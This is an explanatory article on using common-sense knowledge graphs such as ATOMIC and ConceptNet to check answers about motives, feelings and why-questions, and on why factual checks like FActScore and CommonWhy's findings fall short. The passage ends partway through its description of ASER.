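# Common-Sense Knowledge Graphs Such as ATOMIC for Checking Answers That Depend on Everyday Reasoning

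## What everyday-reasoning answers claim, and what counts as checking them

A common-sense knowledge graph is a database of ordinary expectations about objects, events and people. It records, for example, that someone who receives a compliment will probably feel flattered, or that a person making coffee first has to put coffee in the filter. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) presented the best known graph of this kind for events, with some 877,000 if-then inferences collected from paid online workers. Because programs can query such a graph, it offers a way to check answers where an encyclopedia is little help, such as why someone acted, what an event will lead to, or how a person will feel.

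### Factoid and non-factoid answers

A factoid answer names a single fact, such as a date, a place or a person. *Typed-RAG* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the capital of France as an example and describes the match between question and answer as one to one. A non-factoid answer explains, advises or predicts. *A Non-Factoid Question-Answering Taxonomy* (Bolotova, Blinov and colleagues) sorts non-factoid questions into six categories: instruction, reason, evidence-based, comparison, experience and debate. Questions that open with "why does" belong to the reason category, where the expected answer is a list of reasons with evidence.

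Researchers draw the line between factoid and non-factoid questions differently. Bolotova and colleagues treat requests for definitions and descriptions as non-factoid because a good answer takes a whole passage. The guidelines in *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of language models on information-seeking queries, classify them as factoid because a reader can trace the answers to an authoritative source. Traceability is the more useful test for someone checking answers, who can compare a claim with its source if one exists. There is often no such source for advice, a prediction or an explanation of someone's behaviour. Long answers also mix claims that can be traced to a source with claims that can't, so it makes more sense to classify the claims than the questions.

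A small user study by Bolotova and colleagues hints at the practical difference. Twelve participants wrote 336 questions, other participants answered them, and the researchers also collected any answer text shown on Google's results page. The askers rated the usefulness of both from 0 to 4. The Google text scored higher on evidence-based questions (2.71 against 2.29), while the human answers scored higher on reason questions (2.69 against 2.15). The evidence is thin because each category had only 48 questions and the researchers report a statistically significant gap only for debate questions. The study also appeared in 2022, before chatbots that write their own explanations came into wide use.

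Another difficulty with why-questions is that several answers can be right at once. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) presents 15,000 why-questions, each of which can have more than one correct answer. One example is why the German politician Katarina Barley would not need a visa to travel to the UK. Her German citizenship explains it, and so would diplomatic status or British citizenship.

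A checker therefore cannot rely on how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Toroghi and colleagues also measured this similarity. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the systems they tested on three standard measures of textual similarity, yet a language model acting as judge rated only 44 to 46% of its answers correct, against 68 to 69% for OpenAI's o3. Newer models have since overtaken both, but stronger models do not fix the mismatch because it comes from the measures.

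### Common-sense knowledge in the form of a graph

Common-sense knowledge is what people learn about how the world works by living in it. It concerns people, objects and events in general, whereas a factual knowledge base such as Wikidata stores facts about named individuals. Attempts to write it down for machines go back to John McCarthy's Advice Taker of 1959. Much of the later work, including the crowdsourced graph ConceptNet, dealt mainly with words, categories and objects. ATOMIC moved the emphasis to events and the people in them.

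Researchers do not agree on an exact definition of a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines one broadly as a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, with nodes for things of interest and edges for relations between them. "Knowledge base" and "knowledge graph" mean much the same in practice. An edge and the nodes at its two ends form a triple, which consists of a head, a relation and a tail. An example of a factual triple is (Marie Curie, wonAward, Nobel Prize in Physics). A common-sense triple has the same structure but names no individual, as in (PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, xIntent, to be nice). PersonX is whoever performs the act, and xIntent is the ATOMIC relation for that person's intention. ATOMIC's heads and tails are short free-text phrases, so the graph can cover feelings and motives, but exact lookup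 is harder than in a database of names.

### Maya and the diary

Suppose someone asks: "Maya's friend read her diary aloud at a party. Why did Maya leave?" A system replies: "Maya felt humiliated and wanted to get away. Her friend had done it to comfort her."

Two things here need no check, because the question supplies them: the friend read the diary aloud, and Maya left. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a why-question as containing a presupposition of this kind, a statement that the asker takes as true and wants explained. The answer adds three inferences:

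- Maya felt humiliated, which is a feeling.
- Maya wanted to get away, which is a want.
- Maya's friend read the diary in order to comfort her, which is an intention.

Most people would expect both the feeling and the want. They are also consistent with each other, since humiliation commonly makes people want to leave the room, and wanting to leave explains leaving.

The claim about the friend's intention is suspect because people don't normally comfort someone by reading their private writing to a crowd. A more natural guess is that the friend wanted a laugh, attention, or revenge. No fact contradicts the claim, since the question doesn't mention a motive, no database holds one, and people do sometimes hurt those they mean to help. The claim also fits badly with the sentence before it. If the friend meant to comfort Maya but humiliated her, something went wrong, and the answer doesn't explain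 what (the friend may have misjudged the mood, for example).

Intentions are harder to establish than many other causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts planets, which are round because of physics, with ball bearings, which are round because their designers wanted them to be. An explanation of the second kind is a claim about what someone intended, which an outsider can only infer from what that person did and said.

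"Maya felt humiliated and wanted to get away" completely answers the question, which wasn't about the friend's motive. The main argument for checking each inference separately is that a single verdict on the whole reply would blend a good explanation with a doubtful one.

### True, plausible in general, plausible here

Someone checking the claim about the friend could be asking whether it is true, whether it is plausible in general, or whether it is plausible in this situation. The answers can easily differ, and a method that helps with one question may be useless for another.

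Whether an answer is true depends on what happened, so establishing the friend's motive would require evidence about that friend, such as a message she sent beforehand or her own account. Maya is invented, so no such evidence exists. Nor does it exist for any other hypothetical question, or for a prediction until the outcome is known.

Plausibility in general is the degree to which a statement is likely or acceptable in ordinary circumstances. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) extended ATOMIC to objects, event order and hindrances in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*. They asked crowd workers to rate triples as always or often true, sometimes true or likely, far-fetched or never true, or invalid because they made no sense. They counted the first two ratings as acceptance and the last two as rejection, and took the majority view of three workers. A plausible claim can still be false, since Maya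 may have left to catch the last bus, and an implausible one can be true if her friend has a strange idea of comfort.

Whether an answer is plausible in this situation depends on what else is known about the case. Common-sense conclusions are defeasible, meaning that they normally hold but people may withdraw them when they learn more. As a working definition, *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) calls a hypothesis defeasible, given a premise, if some update consistent with that premise would make a person think the hypothesis less likely. Such an update is called a weakener, and an update that makes the hypothesis seem more likely is called a strengthener. For example, people told that a drinking glass fell conclude that it broke, until they hear that it fell onto a pile of laundry. Similarly, ATOMIC links adopting a cat with feeling loved, which becomes less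 likely if the person needs a barn cat to deal with mice.

Both kinds of update can be added to Maya's case without contradicting the original question. If she had handed over the diary herself and asked her friend to read out the funny parts, humiliation would be a poor guess. Comfort would be a reasonable guess if she had spent the evening saying that nobody liked her, and the passage described how much her friends had done for her.

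A graph such as ATOMIC mainly helps check whether an answer is plausible in general. As Rudinger and colleagues observe, it encodes rules about generic situations without stating their exceptions. A person, or a model that reads the details, has to judge separately whether a rule holds in a particular case.

### Why a missing entry does not show that a claim is false

Suppose a checker looks up the diary event and finds no triple that gives comfort as the intention. Whether this gap refutes the answer depends on how the checker interprets missing triples. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) describe the two standard interpretations in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*. Anything missing from the database is false under the closed-world assumption and unknown under the open-world assumption.

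In their example, a small database lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland and nothing else. If the question is whether she was a citizen of Australia, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". "No" is correct here, but the database also lacks her Russian and French citizenships, so the closed-world answer would be wrong for those. The closed-world assumption works when the data is known to be complete, as with a company's list of its own staff.

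Common-sense graphs cannot be assumed complete. Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues (2022) point out in *UnCommonSense* that Ascent, a graph extracted from web text, has no entry for elephants having eyes. ATOMIC has gaps for a different reason. For each event and relation, Sap and colleagues asked up to three workers for at most four inferences each, so even a well-covered event has at most about a dozen inferences per relation. People could want many more than a dozen things after a friend reads their diary aloud.

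It is unclear what a complete list of motives or reactions would include, just as it is for hobbies. Razniewski and colleagues note that one can list every member of the United Nations, but that Albert Einstein's hobbies have no definite number because it is uncertain whether going for a walk or eating chocolate should count.

Explicit negative entries would avoid the problem, but graphs contain few of them. Arnaout and colleagues put the share in ConceptNet below 2%, and many of those are useless, such as the statement that an envelope is not alive. In ATOMIC 2020, the only relation with a negative name, NotDesires, accounts for 2,838 of the 1.33 million triples.

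Arnaout and colleagues also tried to infer useful negative statements from the graph's gaps. For a concept such as "elephant", their method finds comparable concepts (tiger, lion, horse) and treats anything the graph records about them but not about elephants as a possible negative. In their example, this correctly suggests that elephants cannot jump, but it also wrongly suggests that they do not eat grass. The method drops the second candidate only after checking it with a language model. So even among closely similar concepts, a gap needs support from a second source before it can count against a claim.

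For Maya, the missing entry doesn't settle whether the claim about comfort is true. Existing entries for the same or a similar event are more useful to a checker. If all the recorded intentions are to tease or embarrass someone, the claim about comfort is less plausible, though it could still be true.

### Comparing a checker with people, and the order of the work

To test whether a checker's verdicts are reliable, researchers have people judge the same claims. If the checker and the people both give graded scores, the Spearman correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree, from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (reverse order). If both give yes-or-no verdicts, precision is the share of the checker's flagged claims that people also reject, and recall is the share of the claims people reject that the checker also flags. For example, if people reject 20 of 100 claims and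 the checker flags 25, including 15 of those 20, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%.

The whole task, from an unchecked answer to a verdict one can rely on, has these steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims, and set aside those that a factual source can settle.
2. Choose a graph whose relations match the remaining claims, for instance one with feelings and intentions if the claims are about people.
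3. For events that the graph lacks, generate the missing inferences with a model such as COMET, a language model that its developers trained on common-sense graphs to produce a tail for any head and relation.
4. Turn each claim into a triple, compare it with what the graph or the model yields, and compute a compatibility score, a number for how well the two agree.
5. Compare the result with that of other checkers, such as a plausibility model, which scores a statement directly without looking anything up, or a general language model acting as judge.
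6. If the system that writes the answers is open to change, try giving it the relevant common-sense knowledge before it writes, a practice known as grounding.
7. Test the checker's verdicts against human judgments on claims like the ones it will meet in use.

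## Why factual knowledge bases do not settle these answers

Programs already check factual claims against encyclopedias and databases, and the method works for the names, dates and places in an answer. But an explanation also needs a general rule that connects the facts to the event, and factual sources seldom record such rules.

### How a factual check works

FActScore is a widely used check that measures how much of a text a trusted source supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, designed it for long texts by language models. It has three steps:

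1. Split the text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each.
2. Look up each atomic fact in a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and mark it as supported or not supported.
3. Report the supported share.

For a text y with a set A of atomic facts, the score is:

> f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ s(a)

Here |A| is the number of atomic facts, and s(a) is 1 if the source supports fact a and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every fact in A, so a text with ten atomic facts scores 70% if the source supports seven of them. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered.

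Splitting sentences into atomic facts matters because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts. In ChatGPT's biographies, the average sentence contained 4.4 atomic facts, and about 40% of sentences contained both kinds.

To test the measure, Min and colleagues asked three systems from late 2022 for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT drafted lists of atomic facts, freelancers corrected the lists, and other freelancers checked each fact against the English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which has a built-in search engine, 71.5%.

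This work cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built automated versions. In the simplest Wikipedia-based version, a program retrieves passages and a language model then labels the fact true or false. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. But the score is an average, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is less dependable on individual facts, which are what someone checking a single answer cares about.

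The definition also assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, makes the same assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the conditions fairly well. They also warn that the score does not apply to nuanced, open-ended or debatable facts, and a friend's motive for reading out a diary is all three.

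### A good explanation can score 0% and a useless one 100%

Wikipedia supports none of the three claims in the answer about Maya, so the answer scores 0%. The two sensible inferences get the same mark as the doubtful one.

This happens because FActScore counts a missing fact against the text, much as the closed-world assumption would. That is often reasonable for biographies. Min and colleagues' annotators rejected a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* because neither her Wikipedia article nor the film's mentioned the other. An article about an actress usually lists her notable films, so a missing film is real evidence that she was not in it. This reasoning does not extend to what Maya felt, because no article lists that.

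A question from CommonWhy, the set of why-questions by Toroghi and colleagues, shows the opposite failure. It asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah as president of South Korea. An is a North Korean gymnast born in 2003, and Choi became president in 1979. The dataset accepts three answers: An is not a South Korean citizen, An was born long after Choi took office, and Choi did not come to power through a public election.

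Here is how a factual check would score three possible replies:

| Reply | Supported facts | Score | Does it explain why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a gymnast. | 1 of 1 | 100% | No |
| She was born in 2003, and Choi became president in 1979. | 2 of 2 | 100% | Yes |
| She was born in 1985, and Choi became president in 1979. | 1 of 2 | 50% | The reasoning holds, but her birth year is wrong |

An's occupation doesn't explain the conclusion, because gymnasts can vote like anyone else. The dates do explain it, because people can't vote before they are born, a rule that hardly anyone would bother to state. The check looks up each atomic fact separately and never tests whether the facts support the conclusion.

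Adding the rule to the reply doesn't help much. Wikipedia is unlikely to contain a sentence saying that people can't vote before birth, or one saying that gymnasts can vote. A strict check would therefore reject both the good rule ("nobody can vote before birth") and the bad one ("gymnasts can't vote"). In the automated version, the language model might well tell them apart, but its verdict would then come from what it learned in training rather than from the source.

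Min and colleagues gave their annotators a third label, "irrelevant", for facts clearly unrelated to the prompt, and such facts lowered the score. To apply that label to the gymnast fact, an annotator has to supply the common-sense knowledge that being a gymnast has no bearing on the right to vote.

The score also does not measure what a text leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is largely accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. An explanation that leaves out its main step can likewise score well.

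### What CommonWhy found

Toroghi and colleagues designed CommonWhy so that Wikidata contains every fact needed to answer its 15,000 questions. A system that fails on them can't blame a gap in the graph. Each entry has a question, identifiers for the entities it names, the relevant triples, one or more accepted answers, and a common-sense axiom. The axiom is the general rule that links the facts to the thing the question asks about. In simplified form, it looks like this:

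> possible cause AND facts about the entities AND comparisons between them ⇒ effect

In An's case, the possible cause is that she was born in 2003, the fact is that Choi became president in 1979, and the comparison is that 2003 is later than 1979. The effect is that she couldn't have voted for him. To answer the question, a system has to reason backwards from the effect to a cause that would make the rule apply, which philosophers call abduction.

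The researchers took some axioms from earlier datasets and had GPT-5.1 propose similar ones. They kept only the proposals that two people both judged valid. They then turned each axiom into a question with blanks, such as why person A wouldn't need a visa to attend event B, and filled the blanks with Wikidata entities that met the axiom's conditions.

Because facts about a particular person can suggest extra explanations, two annotators also read the triples for each question and listed any other plausible causes. Only causes that both annotators found went into the dataset, which keeps out bad answers but also omits any valid cause that only one noticed. GPT-4o judged a reply correct if it was logically equivalent to at least one accepted answer. A reply that gave an omitted cause could therefore be marked wrong, so the reported scores may be somewhat too low.

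The researchers divided the questions into two halves according to how many triples Wikidata has about the entities. Both halves use the same axioms, so they differ in how well known the entities are and not in the reasoning required. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the seven systems they tested:

| System | Rare entities | Popular entities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% |
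| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| KGR, using GPT-5.1 | 56.2% | 62.3% |
| KB-Binder, using GPT-5.1 | 18.5% | 20.5% |

KB-Binder translates a question into a formal database query. This works for a question like "Where was she born?", because a triple contains the answer. If the question is why An couldn't have voted, a query can at best fetch the relevant dates, since the reason isn't stored in any triple.

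KGR is more informative because it includes a factual check. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting* (2023) describes how the method extracts the factual claims in a model's draft, verifies them against a knowledge graph and revises the draft. KGR significantly improved results on three sets of factual questions. On CommonWhy, GPT-5.1 scored about one point lower with KGR on rare entities and about two points higher on popular ones.

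So correcting the facts did little to improve the explanations. KGR may have failed to find the right triples or to recognise which claims needed them, and either failure would lower its score, so the comparison can't show what a perfect factual check would have achieved. Still, if factual mistakes were the main reason for GPT-5.1's wrong answers, we would expect a larger gain from a method that corrects them, especially when Wikidata has all the facts.

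Entity popularity made less difference than one might expect. The drop from popular to rare entities was 3.4 points for GPT-5.1, 6.1 for KGR and 0.6 for o3. With 7,500 questions in each half, the o3 drop could easily be chance.

Newer models have overtaken these systems, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current system answers such questions correctly. The comparison of GPT-5.1 with and without KGR should remain useful for longer, because the model is the same in both conditions.

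CommonWhy tests whether systems can answer questions, so applying its results to checking answers is an inference. Checking may be easier, because a checker only has to judge whether a proposed cause leads to the effect, while an answering system has to find the cause. But both tasks require the rule that links the cause to the effect, and Wikidata does not supply it.

Toroghi and colleagues also ran FActScore on the answers that the judge had marked correct, using Wikidata first and Wikipedia as a fallback. Every model got a modest score, and the scores were lower for rare entities. The researchers conclude that even correct explanations often contain false facts, though some of the unsupported statements may have been true facts missing from both sources, or general rules that neither states. Even so, an answer can give a sound reason and still get a date wrong. It can also get every date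 right without giving a reason, so a checker has to assess both the reasoning and the facts.

### Writing the rule down

Two earlier projects from the same research group made the rule explicit. *CoLoTa*, by Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025), is a set of 3,300 questions and claims, each with a written inference rule. The researchers took items from existing collections, which had questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and replaced the famous entities with obscure ones. They kept the true-or-false format.

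A true-or-false answer is weak evidence of how a system reached it, because guessing is right half the time when true and false answers are equally common. The researchers therefore scored the facts and the reasoning in the responses separately. OpenAI's o1 scored lower on both when the entities were obscure, so a checker shouldn't assume that a model that reasons well about Aristotle will apply the same rule correctly to an obscure person.

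*Right for Right Reasons* (Toroghi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for answering questions from a knowledge graph. A language model first states the common-sense axiom that the question depends on. The method then looks for triples that satisfy each of the axiom's premises. One example is whether a traveller needs separate visas to see the Venus of Willendorf and attend the 2024 Summer Olympics. A suitable axiom is that one short-stay visa covers any two places in the Schengen area. The method can then use the graph to confirm that the figurine is in Austria, that the Games were in France, and that both countries are in the Schengen area.

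This is an advance for someone checking an answer, because the reasoning is written out and a reader can dispute any part of it. But the graph only confirms the premises. The axiom comes from the language model, so an answer with true premises and a bad axiom would pass the check. In "Gymnasts can't vote, and An is a gymnast, so An couldn't have voted", Wikidata would confirm that An is a gymnast, but the rule that gymnasts can't vote would have to be checked some other way.

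### What current graph checkers expect an answer to be

Newer checkers use the structure of factual graphs in more sophisticated ways, but they require a particular kind of answer. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) defines an answer as a set of nodes in a knowledge graph. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, the correct answer is the node for Canberra. A node counts as a hallucination if it isn't among the question's accepted answers.

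KG-Guard starts with the part of the graph that a question-answering system retrieved. It marks the entities the question mentions and the nodes the system proposed as answers, and adds a node to represent the question. A neural network then passes information along the edges, so that the representation of each proposed answer reflects its surroundings. A small classifier then estimates whether each answer is wrong.

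KG-Guard works well on the questions it was built for, with F1 scores of 82.0, 87.4 and 84.3 on three standard sets. F1 combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. KG-Guard also had about 305 times fewer parameters than the checkers based on large language models. When Sawczyn and colleagues sent the flagged answers back to the question-answering system for another try, the F1 score of its answers rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points.

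None of this applies to Maya, because there is no node for "she felt humiliated and wanted to get away". The answering model can't write that explanation itself, since it may only choose nodes from the retrieved graph or say that it doesn't know. For An Chang-ok, the system could return "2003", which is a clue to the explanation, but the reader would have to work out why the year matters.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, define hallucination more broadly. Their detector, LUCID, examines a whole written response, which counts as hallucinated if any statement in it conflicts with objective facts or with the retrieved triples. They annotated responses from three systems by hand and found hallucinations in an average of 29.65% of them.

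In LUCID's main example of the mistakes it targets, a question asks for a business conference that a certain company sponsors. The model picks "Dealmakers Expo" because the name sounds right, but the graph lists a different event, "MarketMakers", as a business conference, so a triple is enough to show the mistake. In principle, LUCID's definition could also cover a bad explanation, if an annotator decided that "because she is a gymnast" conflicts with the facts. But the questions in its benchmarks ask for entities, so the detector has little opportunity to learn to spot bad reasons.

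### Why searching more text is not enough

Wikidata contains only what fits into triples. Text can express far more, so a checker that searches the web, or at least all of Wikipedia, might find the missing rules there.

A checker can settle some why-questions by looking up the answer. Toroghi and colleagues discuss WikiWhy, a dataset built from Wikipedia sentences with phrases such as "because" and "due to". One of its questions asks why thousands of people left their homes in northeastern China, and the answer is flooding after a typhoon. An article states both the event and its cause, so a checker can find the passage and compare. Most WikiWhy questions have answers of this kind. For CommonWhy, Toroghi and colleagues chose questions whose reasoning is not written down.

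Everyday rules are hard to find in text because people rarely write what their readers already know. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) calls this reporting bias and argues that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. For example, people write about murder far more than about blinking, although everybody blinks and very few people commit murder.

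Reporting bias causes two problems for a checker. The checker may find no passage, as with the rule about voting before birth, or it may find many passages that describe unusual cases. A search for friends who read out diaries will probably return fiction, advice columns and stories that someone thought worth telling. The friend in a novel might well have a surprising motive, because an ordinary one would make a less interesting story.

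The bias has limits, because novels and advice columns do describe feelings and motives, often in detail, and a language model trained on millions of them can learn a pattern that no single passage states. Toroghi and colleagues relied on this when they had GPT-5.1 propose axioms, and they cite near-perfect results for language models on several older tests of general common sense. A large body of text therefore contains more everyday knowledge than a search for a particular passage would suggest. But a checker that uses a language model to draw on that knowledge relies on the model's judgment and has no passage to show a reader who disagrees.

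A more direct way to avoid reporting bias is to ask people for what they wouldn't normally write down, as Sap and colleagues did for ATOMIC.

### Sorting the claims in an answer

Before choosing a method, a checker should sort the claims in an answer by what could settle them:

- Claims about named entities go to a factual source. "An Chang-ok was born in 2003" is one, and so is "Choi Kyu-hah became president in 1979".
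- Claims about people and events in general go to a common-sense graph or a model. An example is "Someone whose friend reads their diary aloud will feel humiliated".
- Mixed claims need splitting first. "An couldn't have voted for Choi because she was born in 2003" contains a date for the factual source and depends on an unstated rule, which the checker has to write out and judge separately.

A claim can name someone without being factual. For example, no source describes the Maya in "Maya felt humiliated." A useful test is to replace the name with "someone" and include the situation. People can still judge "Someone felt humiliated after a friend read their diary aloud" from experience, but "Someone was born in 2003" can't be checked as intended because it no longer identifies the person.

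Some claims about the motives of real people can be checked against a source. If a politician explained a resignation in an interview, the checker can consult the interview, although the explanation may not be honest. Without such a source, the checker can only say whether the motive is plausible for someone in that position, and should not report a plausible motive as a confirmed one.

Rules also need sorting, because some of them have a source. A government website can settle whether German citizens need a visa for a short visit to another country, because that is a matter of law. But no such authority establishes that people can't vote before they are born, or that they don't usually comfort a friend by embarrassing her.

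The explanation in a mixed claim fails if a necessary date is wrong, even if the rule is sound. If the dates are right but the rule is doubtful, the checker should report the facts as supported and the explanation as implausible, so the reader can see which part to question.

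## Choosing a graph: what ATOMIC and its alternatives record

After sending the factual claims to a factual source, a checker needs a graph with suitable relations for the remaining claims. Common-sense graphs differ greatly in the relations they record. Some mostly describe objects or words, and few contain much about motives and feelings.

### ATOMIC's nine relations

ATOMIC has nine relations for describing an event. Relations whose names start with x concern PersonX, and those starting with o concern other people, such as PersonY. The table gives all nine for "PersonX gives PersonY gifts", an example from Hwang and colleagues.

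| Relation | What the tail describes | Tail for the gift | Group | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why PersonX does it | to be thoughtful | Cause | Yes |
| xNeed | What PersonX has to do first | buy the presents | Cause | Yes |
| xAttr | How others see PersonX | generous | Trait | No |
| xReact | How PersonX feels afterwards | good about oneself | Effect | No |
| xWant | What PersonX wants to do next | to hug PersonY | Effect | Yes |
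| xEffect | What happens to PersonX | gets hugged | Effect | No |
| oReact | How others feel afterwards | appreciated | Effect | No |
| oWant | What others want to do next | to open the gift | Effect | Yes |
| oEffect | What happens to others | blushes | Effect | No |

Sap and colleagues group ATOMIC's relations in two ways. The first grouping separates causes, which precede the event, from effects, which follow it, and traits, which describe the person who acted. The second separates four voluntary relations, which cover what people intend, prepare or want, from the other five, which cover what they feel, what happens to them and how they come across.

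The right relation depends on which event the claim belongs to, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. For example, if the event is her friend reading the diary, "Maya wanted to get away" belongs under oWant, because the friend is PersonX and Maya is PersonY. If the event is Maya leaving the party, she is PersonX and getting away is her xIntent. The doubtful claim, that the friend meant to comfort her, is an xIntent of the first event.

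### How ATOMIC was built

Sap and colleagues started with 24,313 common events, such as "PersonX drinks coffee". They took the phrases from stories, books, Google's counts of word sequences and Wiktionary's list of idioms. They replaced people with PersonX, PersonY and so on, and replaced details that were too rare with a blank, so "drinks dark roast in the morning" could become "drinks ___ in the morning". If an event involved several people, crowd workers decided which mentions referred to the same person, since "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" and "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" have very different implications.

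Other workers then answered questions about each event in their own words. Sap and colleagues decided against a fixed list of labels because it would take workers longer to learn and would limit what they could express. But two workers with the same idea often word it differently, which creates two separate tails.

The result was 877,108 triples. About 521,000 of them lead to another event, 213,000 to a feeling or intention, and 143,000 to a trait.

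To check quality, Sap and colleagues showed the inferences for 100 events to other workers, who judged 86.2% of them valid on average. The figure ranged from 95% for xReact to 78% for xAttr. That ranking may not be reliable, since Hwang and colleagues later found 91% of ATOMIC's xAttr triples acceptable in a different sample. Because the workers did not judge roughly one inference in seven valid, a claim that agrees with several entries has better support than one that agrees with only one.

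### What ATOMIC 2020 adds

ATOMIC 2020 has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. It keeps the original nine, which still account for about 69% of the triples, and adds seven for physical things and seven for events. The two largest additions are HinderedBy and ObjectUse.

HinderedBy has 106,658 triples about what could stop an event from happening. Hwang and colleagues rephrased ATOMIC's events as wishes, such as "PersonX wants to adopt a cat", and asked workers what might get in the way. The answers included an allergy, a lack of pet stores nearby and a landlord who doesn't allow pets. A checker can use these entries to test claims about why something did not happen, which ATOMIC's original relations do not cover. It can also use them to test predictions, since someone is less likely to adopt a cat if the question mentions an allergy.

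However, HinderedBy does not list exceptions to the other relations. An entry may record that an allergy can stop someone from adopting a cat, but it does not cover when a person who has adopted one will not feel loved.

ObjectUse has 165,590 triples about what people do with everyday objects. Workers named the things needed for an event and their normal uses, then suggested unusual but feasible uses in a second round. A popcorn bucket normally holds popcorn, for example, but someone might wear it as a hat to a costume party. A match under ObjectUse therefore shows only that a use is possible, not that it is normal.

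Some of the new relations have few triples. xReason, which would be the most useful of them for why-questions, has only 334. It covers reasons that are not intentions, as when someone walks because their car has broken down. Causes, which covers things like bad weather leading to a power cut, has 376. Before relying on a relation, a checker should look at how many triples it has as well as its definition.

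### How people rated the graphs

Hwang and colleagues drew 3,000 random triples from each of four graphs and had crowd workers rate them on the plausibility scale described earlier. The ConceptNet sample came from a subset of 300,000 common-sense triples, because most of the full graph concerns words and categories.

| Graph | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 91.3% | 6.5% |
| ConceptNet | 88.6% | 7.5% |
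| ATOMIC | 88.5% | 10.0% |
| TransOMCS | 41.7% | 53.4% |

The raters gave no judgment on the remaining triples, less than 5% of each sample. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 (0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Small differences in the table are therefore weak grounds for preferring one graph over another. Hwang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two versions of ATOMIC.

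TransOMCS, by contrast, scored low because many of its 18.48 million triples make little sense, such as the entry that a dandelion is used for "love". A program produced them from the grammatical structure of sentences on sites such as Wikipedia, Yelp and Reddit. Even among the top 1% of its triples, the raters accepted only 65.3%. A checker that relied on TransOMCS would often find triples that appear to support an implausible claim.

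Hwang and colleagues built one of the graphs they compared, and they selected their raters with a test that used triples from ATOMIC and ConceptNet. Neither fact could plausibly explain a gap of almost 50 points. More importantly, acceptance rates measure only the entries a graph has, so a graph with ten carefully written triples could score 100% and be useless for nearly every answer.

Raters labeled most accepted triples about social life "sometimes or likely" rather than "always or often". Agreement with ATOMIC is therefore a reason to call a claim plausible, but little reason to call it certain.

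### Why the choice of graph matters so much

ATOMIC and ConceptNet share very few triples. Hwang and colleagues found only 0.1% of ATOMIC's triples in ConceptNet and 0.3% of ConceptNet's in ATOMIC, even after matching up corresponding relations, removing punctuation, filler words and most mentions of PersonX, and reducing words to their dictionary forms.

Sap and colleagues had earlier used a looser comparison, in which one ATOMIC relation could match any of several ConceptNet relations. The overlap was highest for wants, at 7%, and was 5% for intents, 2% for reactions and 0% for traits.

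Both comparisons miss paraphrases, so the true overlap in meaning is probably larger. But ATOMIC is about social behaviour, while the common-sense part of ConceptNet is mostly about physical things, so the choice of graph determines which claims a checker can check. If someone looked up Maya's humiliation in ConceptNet and found nothing, the result would mainly reflect what ConceptNet covers.

Using more than one graph helps, and ATOMIC 2020 already includes part of ConceptNet. Hwang and colleagues imported about 172,000 ConceptNet triples after removing dictionary-style entries, so ATOMIC 2020 contains just under half of ConceptNet's common-sense subset. This makes it a sensible default for answers that involve both people and objects.

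### ConceptNet: words and objects

ConceptNet connects words and short phrases. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 21 million edges and 36 relations. Its common-sense content comes largely from Open Mind Common Sense, a website where volunteers entered everyday facts, and from online games designed to collect such facts. Wiktionary is the largest source overall, with 18.1 million edges.

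Much of ConceptNet is about language. In a later version, about 90% of the 3.4 million English triples recorded categories, synonyms and other links between words. ConceptNet also has inferential relations, such as Causes and MotivatedByGoal, but Sap and colleagues estimated that such relations made up only about 1% of the graph.

ConceptNet suits claims about what an object is for, where people keep it or what its parts are. Typical entries are that a net is used for catching fish and that a wheel is part of a car. Each edge has a weight that shows how strongly its sources support it. Hwang and colleagues found in a pilot test that edges with a weight of 0.5 or less were unreliable, so a checker should probably leave them out.

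### ASER: events found in text

ASER is far larger than the other graphs because a program extracted it from text. It has 438 million "eventualities", a linguist's term for activities, states and events, and 648 million edges (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The first version had 194 million eventualities and 64 million edges (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019).

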